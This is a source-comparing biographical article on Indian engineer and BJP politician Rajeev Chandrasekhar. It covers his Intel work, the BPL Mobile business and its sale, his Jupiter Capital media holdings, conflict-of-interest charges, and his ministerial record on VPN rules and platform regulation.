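# Rajeev Chandrasekhar's career: engineer, telecom founder, India's junior IT minister and party leader in Kerala

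## Engineering degrees, Intel and BPL Mobile, to 2005

Rajeev Chandrasekhar (born 31 May 1964) is an Indian engineer, telecom founder and politician of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has led India's national government since 2014. Before entering politics, he worked on processors at Intel and then built and sold a mobile phone company, BPL Mobile. From April 2006 to April 2024 he represented the state of Karnataka in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament, where state legislators elect most members to six-year terms. From July 2021 to June 2024 he was also a Minister of State, a junior minister under a cabinet minister, for electronics and IT and for skill development. In 2024 he narrowly lost an election for a seat in the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house. He became president of the BJP in the southern state of Kerala in March 2025 and won a seat in the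 state assembly in May 2026.

### Manipal, Chicago and Intel

Chandrasekhar, the son of an air force officer, grew up on air force stations. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the Manipal Institute of Technology in Karnataka and a master's in computer science at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago.

His biographers disagree about when he finished his master's degree. According to ITU's *His Excellency, Shri Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, an official biography from his time as a minister, he finished it in 1988 and worked at Intel from 1988 to 1991. In *Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, an August 2005 profile that draws on an interview, the journalist Vir Sanghvi writes that he arrived in Chicago in August 1984 and finished the degree in nine months, which would mean he graduated in 1985.

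The university's own magazine, IIT Magazine (2012), supports the later date, listing him as "M.S. CS '88". His age also makes the later date more likely. In a biography on his website, Rajeev Chandrasekhar describes a first job in India, writing screen-management software for a company called Softech, before he went to the United States. He was twenty in August 1984, which is young to have finished an engineering degree and held a job. Nine months of study ending in the spring of 1988 would have begun in August 1987, so my best guess is that Sanghvi has the length of the course right and the year wrong.

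His role at Intel is harder to establish. According to C-MET's *Shri Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, a profile on a government laboratory's website, he was a senior design engineer on the 80486 processor and then a CPU architect on its successor, the Pentium. A CPU architect decides what units a chip contains and how instructions move through them, and other engineers then turn that plan into circuits. Sanghvi writes that Chandrasekhar became one of only three CPU architects working on the next generation of chips, and that every 486 carries his initials beside those of some thirty other engineers. The Illinois Institute of Technology (2007) called him one of the designers of the Pentium when it gave him an alumni award.

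These sources are profiles and an award citation, all written long after he left Intel, and none is an Intel record. The university documents the degree. The biographies consistently place him on the 486 team, but the initials and the group of three architects come from Sanghvi's interview-based profile. The dates also limit what he can have contributed. Custom PC's *Retro tech the Intel 486* recounts that Intel put John Crawford and Pat Gelsinger in charge of the design in 1985 and launched the chip in 1989. Chandrasekhar arrived in 1988, late in the project. He returned to India two years before the Pentium reached the market in 1993, so he was at Intel for the end of the 486's design and the beginning of the Pentium's.

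### Licences, partners and a borrowed name

Chandrasekhar returned to India because of his marriage to Anju, whose father, T. P. G. Nambiar, founded the BPL electronics group. After the wedding he took a year's leave from Intel. He told Sanghvi that the politician Rajesh Pilot, whom his father had taught to fly, then took him to meet Rajiv Gandhi, the former prime minister, who was in opposition. Pilot, he said, asked him why he did not return and help India prepare for the electronic age. He chose to work in mobile telephony, although software was the more usual choice for an engineer with his background.

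India licensed mobile service by "circle", an area that was usually a state or a large city. An operator had to win each circle separately and build a network there before it had any customers. That took more capital than a returning engineer had, and practical knowledge that was rare in India. Chandrasekhar found partners in France Telecom and the American cellular entrepreneur Craig McCaw, and bid in the first round. When the licences came through in 1994, after litigation, he moved to Mumbai, rented a 1,000-square-foot office and hired young people and former military men. He also borrowed Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees) from IDBI, a development bank. The loan figure comes from Sanghvi's profile alone.

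Chandrasekhar says that during the second round of bidding the telecom minister, Sukh Ram, summoned him twice, avoided coming to the point and finally asked whether there was an older person in his house to talk to. Chandrasekhar took this as a request for a bribe that he had been too inexperienced to understand. He says he lost some telecom circles to a favoured rival and never paid a significant bribe.

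*Cds Financial Services (Mauritius) ... vs Bpl Communications Limited, Vectra* (Shah, 2001), a Bombay High Court judgment, describes the finished structure. A holding company, BPL Communications, owned 74 per cent of the Mumbai operator, and France Telecom owned the other 26 per cent. BPL Communications also owned 51 per cent of a second operator, which covered Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu and Kerala. The American company MediaOne held the other 49 per cent, a stake later held by AT&T Wireless. The licence terms capped foreign equity at 49 per cent and required Indian shareholders to keep management control, so foreign companies needed an Indian partner as much as Chandrasekhar needed them. Foreign financial investors had also bought about 40 per cent of the holding company.

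BPL Mobile used a brand that belonged to the group of Chandrasekhar's father-in-law, Nambiar. Chandrasekhar's lawyers said he paid a fee for the brand and owed the group nothing else. Nambiar later came to disagree strongly.

Licence fees also burdened the industry. Many operators had fallen deep into debt under the original terms, and a 1999 national policy made it possible for them to pay the government a share of revenue instead. Chandrasekhar headed the operators' association and argued publicly for the change. C-MET's profile calls him "a significant contributor" to the policy, which fits his position, though it does not separate his influence from that of the other operators.

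### The merger that failed, 2001 to 2002

By the end of 2000 BPL Communications had few ways to raise money. It could not meet the requirements for a stock market flotation, and its foreign investors opposed issuing new shares. The board considered combining with Hutchison, with Bharti (the owner of Airtel) or with a joint venture of the Birla group, the Tata group and AT&T, which the industry called Batata. The company signed with Batata on 27 June 2001.

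The partners planned to put their mobile businesses into one new company. According to Shah's judgment, Batata would hold 50.68 per cent and the BPL side, including France Telecom and MediaOne, would hold 49.32 per cent. BPL Communications alone would hold about 33 per cent, making it the largest shareholder, while Birla, Tata and AT&T would each have just under 17 per cent. In the Aditya Birla Group's announcement of the deal, the partners said the company would have close to a million subscribers, over 24 per cent of India's mobile users. The deal excluded BPL's Maharashtra business, which BPL was to sell separately.

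BPL Mobile does not appear to have been India's largest mobile operator by subscribers in mid-2001, although Chandrasekhar's biographers, including Sanghvi, write that it was the largest by that year. When the merger was announced, the technology news site CIOL reported that it would push Hutchison, with 800,000 subscribers, down to second place, which implies that Hutchison had been first. BPL may have covered the most territory, or have been the largest at an earlier date.

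Six foreign investors in the company opposed the merger. They told Business Standard, in *Foreign Investors In Bpl Comm Block Merger With Btal*, that they held 39.6 per cent of the votes and had put in $215 million since 1997. The merger would have left them with less than 20 per cent of the combined company, and they complained that BPL's management had shut them out of the negotiations. Their board nominees voted against the deal in July 2001, with one abstaining, but it passed by five votes to three. One of the six, CDC, sued in September.

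CDC argued that BPL Communications was disposing of its whole business and therefore needed a shareholders' vote. The High Court disagreed in December, ruling that the company was exchanging shares in its subsidiaries, which is not the same as selling their businesses. The judges also refused to let CDC vote its preference shares, because the foreign shareholders would then have controlled over 72 per cent of the votes and broken the licence terms. The ruling was a clear win for Chandrasekhar, but the judges noted that winding up BPL Communications, the last step, would still require the foreign shareholders' consent.

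The merger agreement lapsed in 2002, and Idea, as the Batata venture was now called, declined to renew it. Chandrasekhar told Badrinath, in *Newsmaker*, that "other parties", whom he would not name, had wanted to bring down the valuation. Sanghvi repeats market gossip that the Birlas disliked being Chandrasekhar's junior partners. That fits poorly with a report in domain-b's *AV Birla Group to give up cellular business* (2002) that the Birlas were trying to sell their own stake in Idea that August. Sanghvi does not mention the investors' lawsuit, although a Tata official said in November 2001 that it had already slowed the merger. None of this proves who ended the deal. The lawsuit, which grew out of how BPL had treated its own shareholders, is the only one of these obstacles with a court record.

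Much of the damage came from Chandrasekhar's decision to act as if the merger had already happened. BPL stopped investing in Maharashtra, raised no capital and, unlike Batata, did not bid when the government offered a fourth licence in each circle. "Consequences were disastrous," Chandrasekhar told Badrinath. The decision to stop investing in Maharashtra was the strangest, since the merger excluded that circle and BPL would have to run it or sell it either way.

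### CDMA, creditors and a recovery

In the meantime, new competitors had become a second threat to BPL. BPL and the other established operators used GSM, the mobile standard the government had chosen for them. The government now let companies with fixed-line licences offer mobile service too, provided they used a rival technology, CDMA, over what was officially a wireless link to the local exchange. The newcomers, including Reliance Infocomm, avoided the high entry costs the GSM operators had paid.

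Ministers presented CDMA as the cheap, modern option for ordinary people. Chandrasekhar, speaking for the GSM operators, replied that CDMA handsets cost more and that any saving came from lower fees. His better argument was that his company had paid for licences on the understanding that the number of competitors would stay limited. The counterargument is that customers gain from more competitors whatever the incumbents were promised, and the operators never won much public sympathy. According to Sanghvi, the Supreme Court eventually found the policy "malafide and illegal" and ordered fairer terms. His magazine profile does not quote the judgment, so it is limited evidence of what the court held.

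By then BPL Mobile was in default to its lenders. According to Sanghvi's profile, Motorola filed a winding-up petition, asking a court to close the company because it could not pay its debts. Two of the foreign investors, AIG and CDC, took BPL to arbitration in Britain over their losses, and the case was still open in July 2005. Chandrasekhar admitted to several months of self-pity. He blamed large business groups that knew how to turn government policy against a smaller rival. That explanation fits CDMA better than it fits the year without investment.

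The company began its recovery in 2003 by arranging long-term loans of Rs 1,759 crore and equity of Rs 1,489 crore for its three-circle operator, according to Thomas's *BPL Mobile to buy out AT&T*. That December it agreed to buy AT&T Wireless's 49 per cent stake in the operator for an undisclosed price. Management was aiming for revenue of Rs 1,200 crore in the financial year to March 2004.

Revenue was Rs 728 crore. The following year it rose 39 per cent to Rs 1,012 crore, and operating profit rose 42 per cent to Rs 406 crore, according to Business Standard's *BPL family row reaches an end*. Sanghvi gives growth of 14 per cent and then 58 per cent for the two years without saying what grew; it may have been subscribers. The revenue figures are the safer measure, and they show a real turnaround, but one well behind the company's own plan.

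### The lawsuit inside the family

In September 2004 Nambiar asked the Company Law Board, a tribunal for shareholder disputes, to stop his son-in-law, Chandrasekhar, from selling shares in BPL Communications. Nambiar argued that he had founded the company, and that Chandrasekhar had become chairman without investing his own money and then diluted the family's stake. He also alleged that companies under Chandrasekhar's control had bought shares from the BPL group at their face value of Rs 10 and resold them to foreign investors for more than $8 each.

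Chandrasekhar's side answered that the mobile business had always been separate and that Nambiar had declined to buy the new shares the company offered. His counsel told the tribunal that Nambiar held only 7 per cent and had sued to "arm twist" Chandrasekhar into paying Rs 92 crore towards a debt restructuring, according to Rediff's *Nambiar holds 7% in BPL Innovation* (2005).

The tribunal's order of 6 May 2005 is the best evidence on the shareholdings. Balu (2005), in *Bpl Communications Limited And Shri ... vs Shri T.P.G. Nambiar, Electro*, compared the figures in Nambiar's petition with sworn statements the company had filed that April. In the petition, Nambiar's side held 30.19 per cent, Chandrasekhar's 32.42 per cent and the foreign investors 37.39 per cent. According to the company, by July 2004 Nambiar's side held 7.24 per cent, Chandrasekhar's 5.81 per cent and the foreign investors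 20.43 per cent, while two little-known companies, Coimbatore Cablenet and Tayana Consultants, held about 57 per cent.

Nambiar's camp called the two companies fronts. Chandrasekhar's camp told Aggarwal (2005, *'Rajeev sold 57% in BPL Comm'*) that the companies were independent investors and that he managed them with their "mandate and support". Balu did not decide between these versions, but he remarked that the company had not disclosed the change until the tribunal demanded a status report. He ordered it to open its records to Nambiar but refused to tighten the existing limits on share transfers.

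No tribunal ever ruled on the main allegations. On 15 July 2005 Nambiar withdrew the case in return for a financial settlement, which left Chandrasekhar free to sell. Neither side published the sum, but people close to the talks said Nambiar wanted Rs 125 to 150 crore for a television venture with Sanyo.

### What the sale was worth

He signed with the Essar group within the week. The deal valued BPL Communications at nearly Rs 5,200 crore, including Rs 2,600 crore of debt, according to Business Standard's *Essar acquires BPL Comm for Rs 5,200 cr*. That left about Rs 2,600 crore for shareholders.

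The newspaper gives Chandrasekhar's stake as 66 per cent in some places and 64 per cent in another. A proportional share of Rs 2,600 crore would therefore be Rs 1,664 crore to Rs 1,716 crore, or about Rs 1,700 crore. *Essar terminates BPL Mobile deal with Hutchison* (domain-b, 2006) converts the full Rs 5,200 crore to $1.15 billion. At that rate, his stake was worth roughly $370 to 380 million.

Even this is probably more than he personally received. In July 2004 his own group held 5.81 per cent and the two investment companies about 57 per cent, nearly 63 per cent in total. The stake he sold was so close to that total that it very likely included the investment companies' shares, and Business Standard reported that he would not reveal what the sale would fetch "him and his investors". Badrinath wrote that he had "reportedly" received something over Rs 1,000 crore, which is plausible but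 undocumented.

The official figure is much larger. According to ITU's biography, he sold his 64 per cent for $1.1 billion, a figure NDTV repeated in 2024. But that was the value of the entire company, including its debt. On his website, Chandrasekhar more carefully describes an exit "at USD 1.1Billion+", but he also calls BPL Mobile India's first tech unicorn. A unicorn is a private company whose shares are worth at least $1 billion, and BPL's were worth a little under $600 million. He used the money from the sale to start an investment company, Jupiter Capital.

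Essar sold the Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu and Kerala business to Hutchison Essar, its joint venture with the Hong Kong group Hutchison. Hutchison Essar completed the purchase in January 2006, according to Light Reading's *Hutch Essar Completes BPL Buy* (2006). Vodafone later took over Hutchison's side of the venture. The Mumbai network was harder to sell because Hutchison Essar already operated there and government rules restricted common ownership of two operators in one circle. The sale agreement required official approval by 31 July 2006, and the deal lapsed that day without it, Rediff (2006) reported. The Mumbai network, where Chandrasekhar had started, continued as Loop Mobile until it closed in 2014.

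## Jupiter Capital and the Rajya Sabha, 2005 to 2021

Jupiter Capital, which Chandrasekhar founded in 2005 with money from the BPL Mobile sale, buys stakes in other companies and runs many of them as subsidiaries. By 2019 its interests included television news, hotels, medical equipment and aerospace engineering. He also sat in Parliament for nearly all of that time, and most of the criticism of these years concerns the overlap between his business and political roles.

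### How big Jupiter is

The figures usually given for Jupiter are $100 million in starting capital and, later, over $1 billion in "investments and managed assets". The newspaper Udayavani (2021) attributes both to "sources close to" Chandrasekhar.

Company filings suggest a figure smaller than $1 billion. In March 2018 Jupiter reported 58 subsidiaries and a consolidated gross income of Rs 1,026 crore, according to Scroll.in. Scroll.in also found that the three companies that owned almost all of Jupiter's shares valued their holdings at about Rs 314 crore, Rs 547 crore and Rs 678 crore, or roughly Rs 1,540 crore (about $220 million) in total. These are accounting values, and a buyer might have paid much more. Both figures may be right, because "managed assets" can include borrowed money and other investors' money, which also means the $1 billion does not measure what Jupiter's owners were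 worth.

Sources also disagree about how long he was chairman of Jupiter Capital. C-MET dates the company to 2006 and says he was chairman until 2014, but Reporters Without Borders still called him chairman in a 2019 survey of Indian media owners, as did The Week in 2021.

Reporters Without Borders lists Tayana Software Solutions among Chandrasekhar's businesses. Tayana Consultants was one of the two large BPL shareholders that his camp had called independent. The similar names do not prove that the two firms had the same owner, but they give some reason to doubt that Tayana Consultants was independent.

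### Television, a newspaper and Republic

In 2006, Jupiter bought a majority stake in Asianet Communications, which broadcast in Malayalam, the language of Kerala. It started an entertainment channel in Kannada, the language of Karnataka, in 2007. Suvarna News, a Kannada news channel, followed in March 2008, according to *How Rajeev Chandrasekhar influenced the editorial policies at Suvarna News* (Saxena and Dev, 2018).

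That November Jupiter announced a joint venture with Star, the broadcaster owned by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. *Southside Story* (exchange4media, 2008) reported that the venture would become the majority shareholder of Asianet Communications. Star took control in January 2009, according to Disney Star. Chandrasekhar kept the news channels, Asianet News and Suvarna News, in a separate company, Asianet News Network.

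A tax case provides the best record of that company. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Principal Commissioner of Income Tax-4 v. Jupiter Capital Pvt. Ltd* (2025), Jupiter held 99.88 per cent of Asianet News Network. The network's losses eroded its net worth, and the Bombay High Court let it cancel nearly all its shares to set the losses off against its capital. The share count fell from about 153.5 million to 10,000. Jupiter received Rs 3.2 crore, kept its 99.88 per cent stake and claimed a capital loss of Rs 164.5 crore.

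The tax department refused the claim because Jupiter had sold nothing and still owned the same proportion of the company. A tribunal and the Karnataka High Court disagreed. The Supreme Court also ruled for Jupiter on 2 January 2025, reasoning that a shareholder who gives up shares gives up rights even if its percentage stays the same. Jupiter had given up the shares and made the claim by December 2017, when its first appeal failed. It owned almost all of the news network, which was a bad investment for some years. Chandrasekhar may have expected the market to improve, but his critics thought he wanted the influence.

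He also wanted a newspaper, but talks in 2008 with the publisher of the Deccan Herald collapsed, reportedly over its real estate. In 2010 Jupiter bought 26 per cent of Kannada Prabha, a Kannada daily, and in 2011 it raised the stake to 51 per cent in a deal that reportedly valued the paper at close to Rs 300 crore.

His best-known media investment was in Republic TV, an English news channel that the anchor Arnab Goswami launched in May 2017. The News Minute reported that a Chandrasekhar company invested about Rs 30 crore in the channel's parent, ARG Outlier Media, in November 2016. The full sum was about twice that. *From Asianet to Manyavar* (Tiwari and Goyal, 2021) reported that Asianet's news company paid nearly Rs 60 crore for 48,681 convertible preference shares in December 2016, based on a forensic audit that the Mumbai police had filed in a case about television ratings.

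In May 2019 Asianet announced that it had sold part of the holding to Goswami and was now a minority investor, Narasimhan reports in *Rajeev Chandrasekhar's Asianet pares stake in Arnab Goswami's Republic TV*. The News Minute had already reported that Goswami's own holding company, SARG, held more of the equity than Asianet did, although the wording of the announcement suggests that Asianet had held a majority. Between May 2019 and January 2020 Asianet sold nearly 30,000 shares for more than Rs 109 crore, about three times what they had cost. Goswami and SARG bought only about a fifth of them. The largest buyer was Ravi Modi, whose clothing brand Manyavar advertised heavily on Republic.

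The auditors thought the price too high for a company that had lost Rs 19 crore in 2019. They also alleged that about Rs 2 crore of the money SARG paid Asianet had originally come from Asianet, through Goswami's bank account. Republic called the audit "biased, fabricated and malicious". It said that the transfer from Goswami to SARG repaid a loan and that its own revenue had roughly doubled in a year. By the auditors' account, the circular payment made up only about 2 per cent of the sale. The doubts about the price matter more to Asianet's profit, but the auditors reached no finding on them and asked for further investigation.

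### Three terms for Karnataka

Chandrasekhar entered the Rajya Sabha in April 2006 as an independent, elected with the support of legislators from the two parties then governing Karnataka, the BJP and the Janata Dal (Secular), a regional party. Business Standard reported that ten Janata Dal legislators endorsed his nomination and that he told reporters he would promote public-private partnerships in infrastructure. The BJP then gave him the votes its own candidate did not need, according to Business Standard's *Chandrashekar set to enter RS*.

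Chandrasekhar won his first Rajya Sabha term in 2006 as an independent. He got 53 votes, the most of any candidate and more than the 46 needed, while the Kannada novelist U. R. Ananthamurthy, whom the Congress backed, got 24, according to Business Standard's *Chandrashekar wins RS poll with highest votes* (2006). Chandrasekhar won a second term in 2012, again as an independent.

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank where he was a trustee, describes him in those twelve years as "loosely aligned" to the BJP. The tie was closer by the end of that period, after he became vice-chairman in Kerala of the National Democratic Alliance, the coalition the BJP leads, in September 2016. The Caravan's *No Land's Man* (2017), citing an unnamed BJP politician, reports that Amit Shah, then the BJP's president, was due to induct him into the party during a visit to Bengaluru in August 2017. According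 to the politician, the Karnataka unit put the ceremony on Shah's itinerary, but it was missing when the itinerary came back.

In March 2018 Karnataka's legislators elected three Congress candidates and one BJP candidate, Chandrasekhar, to the Rajya Sabha, while the Janata Dal (Secular) boycotted the vote and alleged malpractice, Naim reported. He took his oath as a BJP member on 2 April. The same day he announced that he had left the board of Republic's parent company, effective 31 March, according to The Quint. His third and last term ended on 2 April 2024. The BJP kept the seat with another candidate, Narayansa Bhandage, South First (2024) reported.

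Parliamentary committees examine bills, budgets and policy in more detail than the full house can. C-MET's profile lists him on the finance committee, the Public Accounts Committee, and the select committees on a national sales tax and on property regulation. He also sat on the joint committee of both houses on the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019, India's first attempt at a general privacy statute. The committee was still working on the bill when he became a minister in July 2021. The profile omits his seat on the defence committee, which caused him the most trouble.

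### Section 66A, spectrum and privacy

His clearest result came in the Supreme Court, which he petitioned in 2013 to strike down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act. The section made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online, or false ones meant to annoy, with up to three years in prison. Chandrasekhar argued that its undefined terms restricted speech far more than the constitution allows, and that people would censor themselves for fear of prosecution, according to *Rajeev Chandrashekhar v. Union of India*, a summary of the petition by the digital rights group SFLC.in.

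He also attacked four of the government's 2011 rules for intermediaries, the online services that carry other people's content. The rules listed forbidden material in broad terms and gave a service 36 hours to disable it after a complaint, without a hearing for the person who posted it. They also required services to hand information to government agencies on written request, which he said violated users' privacy.

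In March 2015, the court decided his petition together with several others in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, named after a law student who had sued before him. It struck down section 66A entirely. It kept the intermediary rules but narrowed them, so that a service had to remove content only after a court order or a government notice. Chandrasekhar therefore won his first request and part of his second.

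His view of platforms later shifted. In early 2021, he welcomed the government's new intermediary rules in the Hindustan Times, some months before he became the minister who administered them. The Week quotes him as writing that platforms "have to take responsibility for traceability" when content is inciting or illegal. That is hard to reconcile with the privacy argument in his petition, although the court had by then removed the part of the old rules that made companies judge complaints themselves.

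Chandrasekhar's role in telecom spectrum policy is harder to measure. In 2008 the government issued licences for second-generation (2G) mobile service at 2001 prices, which led to one of India's largest corruption scandals. C-MET's profile says that he was the first to raise the issue in Parliament, in 2007, and was "single handedly responsible" for the government's decision to auction 3G spectrum. He knew the subject and, having sold his own network, had less to gain than the operators. But the profile is the only source for the second claim, which credits one independent member with too much. The auction took place in 2010. The Supreme Court cancelled 122 of the 2G licences in 2012, in cases brought by the Centre for Public Interest Litigation and the politician Subramanian Swamy.

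He introduced a Right to Privacy Bill in 2010 as a private member, without government support, and it did not become law. He also criticised Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, because it had no statute behind it, weak privacy protection and lax checks on who was enrolling. C-MET's profile describes him as a petitioner in the case that led the Supreme Court to recognise a constitutional right to privacy in August 2017. Udayavani's sources describe a smaller role, saying only that he approached the courts "to intervene" over Aadhaar.

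According to the profile, the government addressed Chandrasekhar's objections to Aadhaar only after Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014. Modi's government passed an Aadhaar law in 2016, but it also argued in the privacy case that the constitution guaranteed no general right to privacy, the opposite of what Chandrasekhar had sought.

### The editors and the chairman's views

The conflict-of-interest charge against Chandrasekhar begins with his newsrooms. In *Asianet And The 'Independence' Of Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (2016), the media news site Newslaundry printed an email from Amit Gupta, Jupiter's chief operating officer, to the heads of its outlets. New editorial staff were to be "right of centre", "Pro-India, Pro-Military" and "aligned to Chairman's ideology", and hiring managers had to make sure that candidates met each requirement. The next day, Gupta asked the editors to ignore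 the email. The withdrawal matters, but a senior executive had still seen fit to send the instruction.

Former staff describe less direct control. Shashidhar Bhat, the founding editor of Suvarna News, told Saxena and Dev that Chandrasekhar "never interfered" with him in person over content, but he came to believe that the owner worked through his executives. In late 2009 one of them told Bhat to leave the channel and become Chandrasekhar's political adviser. Bhat's successor was already on the way. H. S. Balram, a director of Asianet News Network from 2011 to 2015, said that Kannada Prabha's policy was to "tilt towards the BJP". A staff member said that Chandrasekhar told a meeting in early 2014 that Suvarna News should no longer look critical of Modi.

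Some of this testimony is anonymous, and some comes from people who left on bad terms or joined competitors. As a counterexample, Chandrasekhar's company later put Sugata Srinivasaraju, a secular editor willing to criticise the BJP, in charge of both Kannada outlets, and Kannada Prabha changed direction under him until he left in March 2017. But in 2018 Asianet founded My Nation, a right-leaning website whose coverage of the 2019 election was visibly pro-Modi, according to Newslaundry's *Are My Nation and Asianet breaking up?* (2019).

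### The defence committee and Axiscades

Jupiter also owned part of Axiscades, an engineering company that supplies the aerospace and defence industries. In December 2016 it held 22.1 per cent, and the company's controlling shareholders as a group held 70.56 per cent, according to *Rajya Sabha MP Rajeev Chandrasekhar’s Defence Deals* (Jacob, 2017). On 28 March 2016 Axiscades announced a contract with the defence ministry for 88 devices that train people to recognise aircraft. Chandrasekhar was then on Parliament's defence committee and also sat on the ministry's consultative committee.

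The fullest version of the charge is *In Whose Interests Do Our Soldiers March?*, a February 2017 opinion piece in The Wire by Sachin Rao, who worked for a Congress party body. Rao argued that the committee gave Chandrasekhar sensitive information and a voice in defence spending, and that his company stood to gain when that spending rose. Chandrasekhar had also introduced a bill to declare Pakistan a state sponsor of terrorism and cut off trade and travel, and his news outlets had been told to hire pro-military people. Each of these activities could help the others. A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it, so Rao did not need to show that Chandrasekhar had ever traded a vote for a contract.

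Chandrasekhar responded with a lawsuit, and on 2 March 2017 a Bengaluru judge ordered The Wire to take down this article and another about Republic without first hearing from the publication. In a statement to Jacob, Chandrasekhar called the articles a Congress attempt to defame him and said the lawsuit was about "holding those who did this, accountable for their actions". The trial court lifted the injunction on 26 February 2019. Rao's affiliation gave Chandrasekhar some reason to suspect a political motive, but his statement, as Jacob reports it, did not explain why an investor in a defence supplier should sit on the defence committee.

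He could have made a better case by pointing out that the committee reviews budgets and policy and does not award contracts, and that Axiscades said it had beaten several competitors, including the state-owned Bharat Electronics. No one has produced evidence that he influenced the order. Rao's suggestion that Chandrasekhar's hostility to Pakistan served his business is also weak, because he was an air force officer's son who had campaigned for veterans for years and hardly needed a commercial reason for it.

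Parliament had also tolerated similar arrangements. Vijay Mallya, who owned an airline, sat on the civil aviation ministry's consultative committee, The Wire reported. This makes Chandrasekhar's case less unusual but no more defensible. He could have given up the defence seats or sold the shares, but he had done neither during the 2016 contract. When the Congress repeated the charge in May 2018, his office declined to comment, Business Standard reported.

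## Minister of State for IT and for skills, 2021 to 2024

Chandrasekhar became a minister on 7 July 2021. That day's notice from Rashtrapati Bhavan, *President of India Allocates Portfolios Among the Members of the Council* (2021), lists him as minister of state at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and at the Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship. The cabinet ministers above him were Ashwini Vaishnaw at MeitY and Dharmendra Pradhan at the skills ministry. Chandrasekhar never had "independent charge", which allows some ministers of state to run a ministry with no cabinet minister above them.

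Chandrasekhar could therefore shape a policy, consult on it and defend it, but Vaishnaw answered for MeitY in the cabinet and took its main bill through Parliament. Vaishnaw also ran the railways and communications ministries, which may be why so much of MeitY's public work fell to Chandrasekhar. He was often the best-known defender of measures that someone else had formally issued.

The president gave him a third post on 7 December 2023, as Minister of State at the water ministry, Jal Shakti, according to Rashtrapati Bhavan's *Press Communique* (2023). One of the ministry's junior ministers, Prahlad Singh Patel, had just resigned. The Cabinet Secretariat's *List of Council of Ministers* (2024) shows Chandrasekhar still holding all three posts on 20 March 2024, serving under Gajendra Singh Shekhawat at the water ministry.

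By then his Rajya Sabha term was nearly over. The BJP had not renominated him and was running him for the Lok Sabha instead, as Udayavani's *3-time RS member, Rajeev Chandrasekhar now takes LS route to enter Parliament* (2024) reported. He could remain a minister after his term ended on 2 April because, under Article 75(5) of the constitution, a minister loses office only after six consecutive months outside both houses. South First's *Kerala BJP leader George Kurian quits as Union minister* describes this rule in a later case. Chandrasekhar therefore had until early October. Two cabinet ministers whose terms ended the same day, Parshottam Rupala and Mansukh Mandaviya, could also stay on, according to DeshGujarat's *Rupala, Mandaviya, Rathwa, Yagnik now ex-MPs of Rajya Sabha* (2024).

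The whole government resigned on 5 June 2024, after the election, and the president asked it to continue until a new one took over, according to Rashtrapati Bhavan's *Press Communique* (2024). Chandrasekhar left office on 9 June.

### Customer records for VPNs

His first major dispute as a minister was over cybersecurity. On 28 April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the MeitY agency that handles cyberattacks, ordered companies to report security incidents within six hours and keep 180 days of system logs in India. The most disputed clause of CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) applied to data centres, cloud services and virtual private network (VPN) providers. A VPN sends a customer's traffic through another server, so websites receive that server's internet address instead of the customer's.

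VPN providers now had to record each customer's verified name, address and phone number, the internet addresses assigned to them and their reason for using the service. They had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left. The penalty for disobeying was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees or both, according to CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022).

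Chandrasekhar released the FAQs on 18 May. Indian Bureaucracy (2022), which carried the government's press release, reports that he called online safety and trust important goals of public policy. The more practical reason given in the directions is that investigators sometimes could not get the information they needed after an incident.

Many VPN companies advertise that they keep no logs. Chandrasekhar told them, "If you don't have the logs, start maintaining the logs," and said that those unwilling to do so should pull out of India. The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022) dates the remark to 22 May. MediaNama (2022) dates it to 18 May, which is more likely, since he was presenting the FAQs that day.

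The main objection was that people use VPNs so that no such record exists, and that a large store of customer identities would attract hackers and invite misuse by officials. CERT-In replied that it would request information case by case after an incident, rather than continuously. That addresses the fear of continuous surveillance, but not the objection to collecting the records.

The companies also overstated their case. ExpressVPN told customers that it would have to store their "usage patterns". The clause on customer records does not require companies to keep browsing history, although the separate duty to keep system logs might have captured some of it.

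The two sides also disagreed about consultation. According to the FAQs, MeitY and CERT-In consulted "stakeholders" in March 2022. The American digital rights group EFF (2022) wrote that there had been no consultation, and that Chandrasekhar had said the government did not need public input because the directions had "no effect on citizens". The government probably consulted industry but not the public. Chandrasekhar's reason for excluding the public is weak, because most of the people whose names VPN companies had to record were ordinary users.

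CERT-In (2022) gave providers until 25 September to set up customer checks and exempted corporate VPNs. Telangana Today reported that NordVPN, Surfshark and ExpressVPN still removed their servers from India. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain, so the removal had little effect on its customers, and the government gained no records.

Smaller Indian firms could not leave so easily. One of them, SnTHosting, said the directions threatened its existence and challenged them in the Delhi High Court, which asked the government to respond, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting’s challenge to legality of CERT-In’s Directions*.

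The government has since tried other methods. In January 2025, after Chandrasekhar had left, the home ministry had Apple and Google remove several VPN apps from their Indian stores, according to Republic World's *Government reportedly bans several VPN apps from Play Store, App Store*. In 2026 it was considering a requirement that VPN companies open a local office and appoint a compliance officer, with personal liability for employees. Vajiram & Ravi's *VPN Regulation in India, Government Weighs Stricter Rules for VPN Providers*, a summary written for civil service candidates, concludes that the 2022 directions "largely failed". That seems right for the large foreign providers. VPNs themselves remained legal in July 2026, according to Vatsa (2026), in *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?*

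### Platforms and the fact-check unit

MeitY twice amended its 2021 rules for intermediaries. The first amendment, of 28 October 2022, let users appeal against a platform's decision to remove a post or leave it up. New Grievance Appellate Committees, whose members the government appointed, heard the appeals. The amendment also required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep prohibited material off their services. Previously, they only had to tell users what the rules were.

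Chandrasekhar argued that the appeal committees were needed because platforms were ignoring complaints. Digital rights groups objected that the government would gain influence over which posts stayed online, including posts about itself. Both arguments have merit, since users whose accounts were closed had little recourse short of a lawsuit before the committees existed, and a committee chosen by ministers is poorly placed to judge complaints about them. Three committees began hearing appeals in March 2023.

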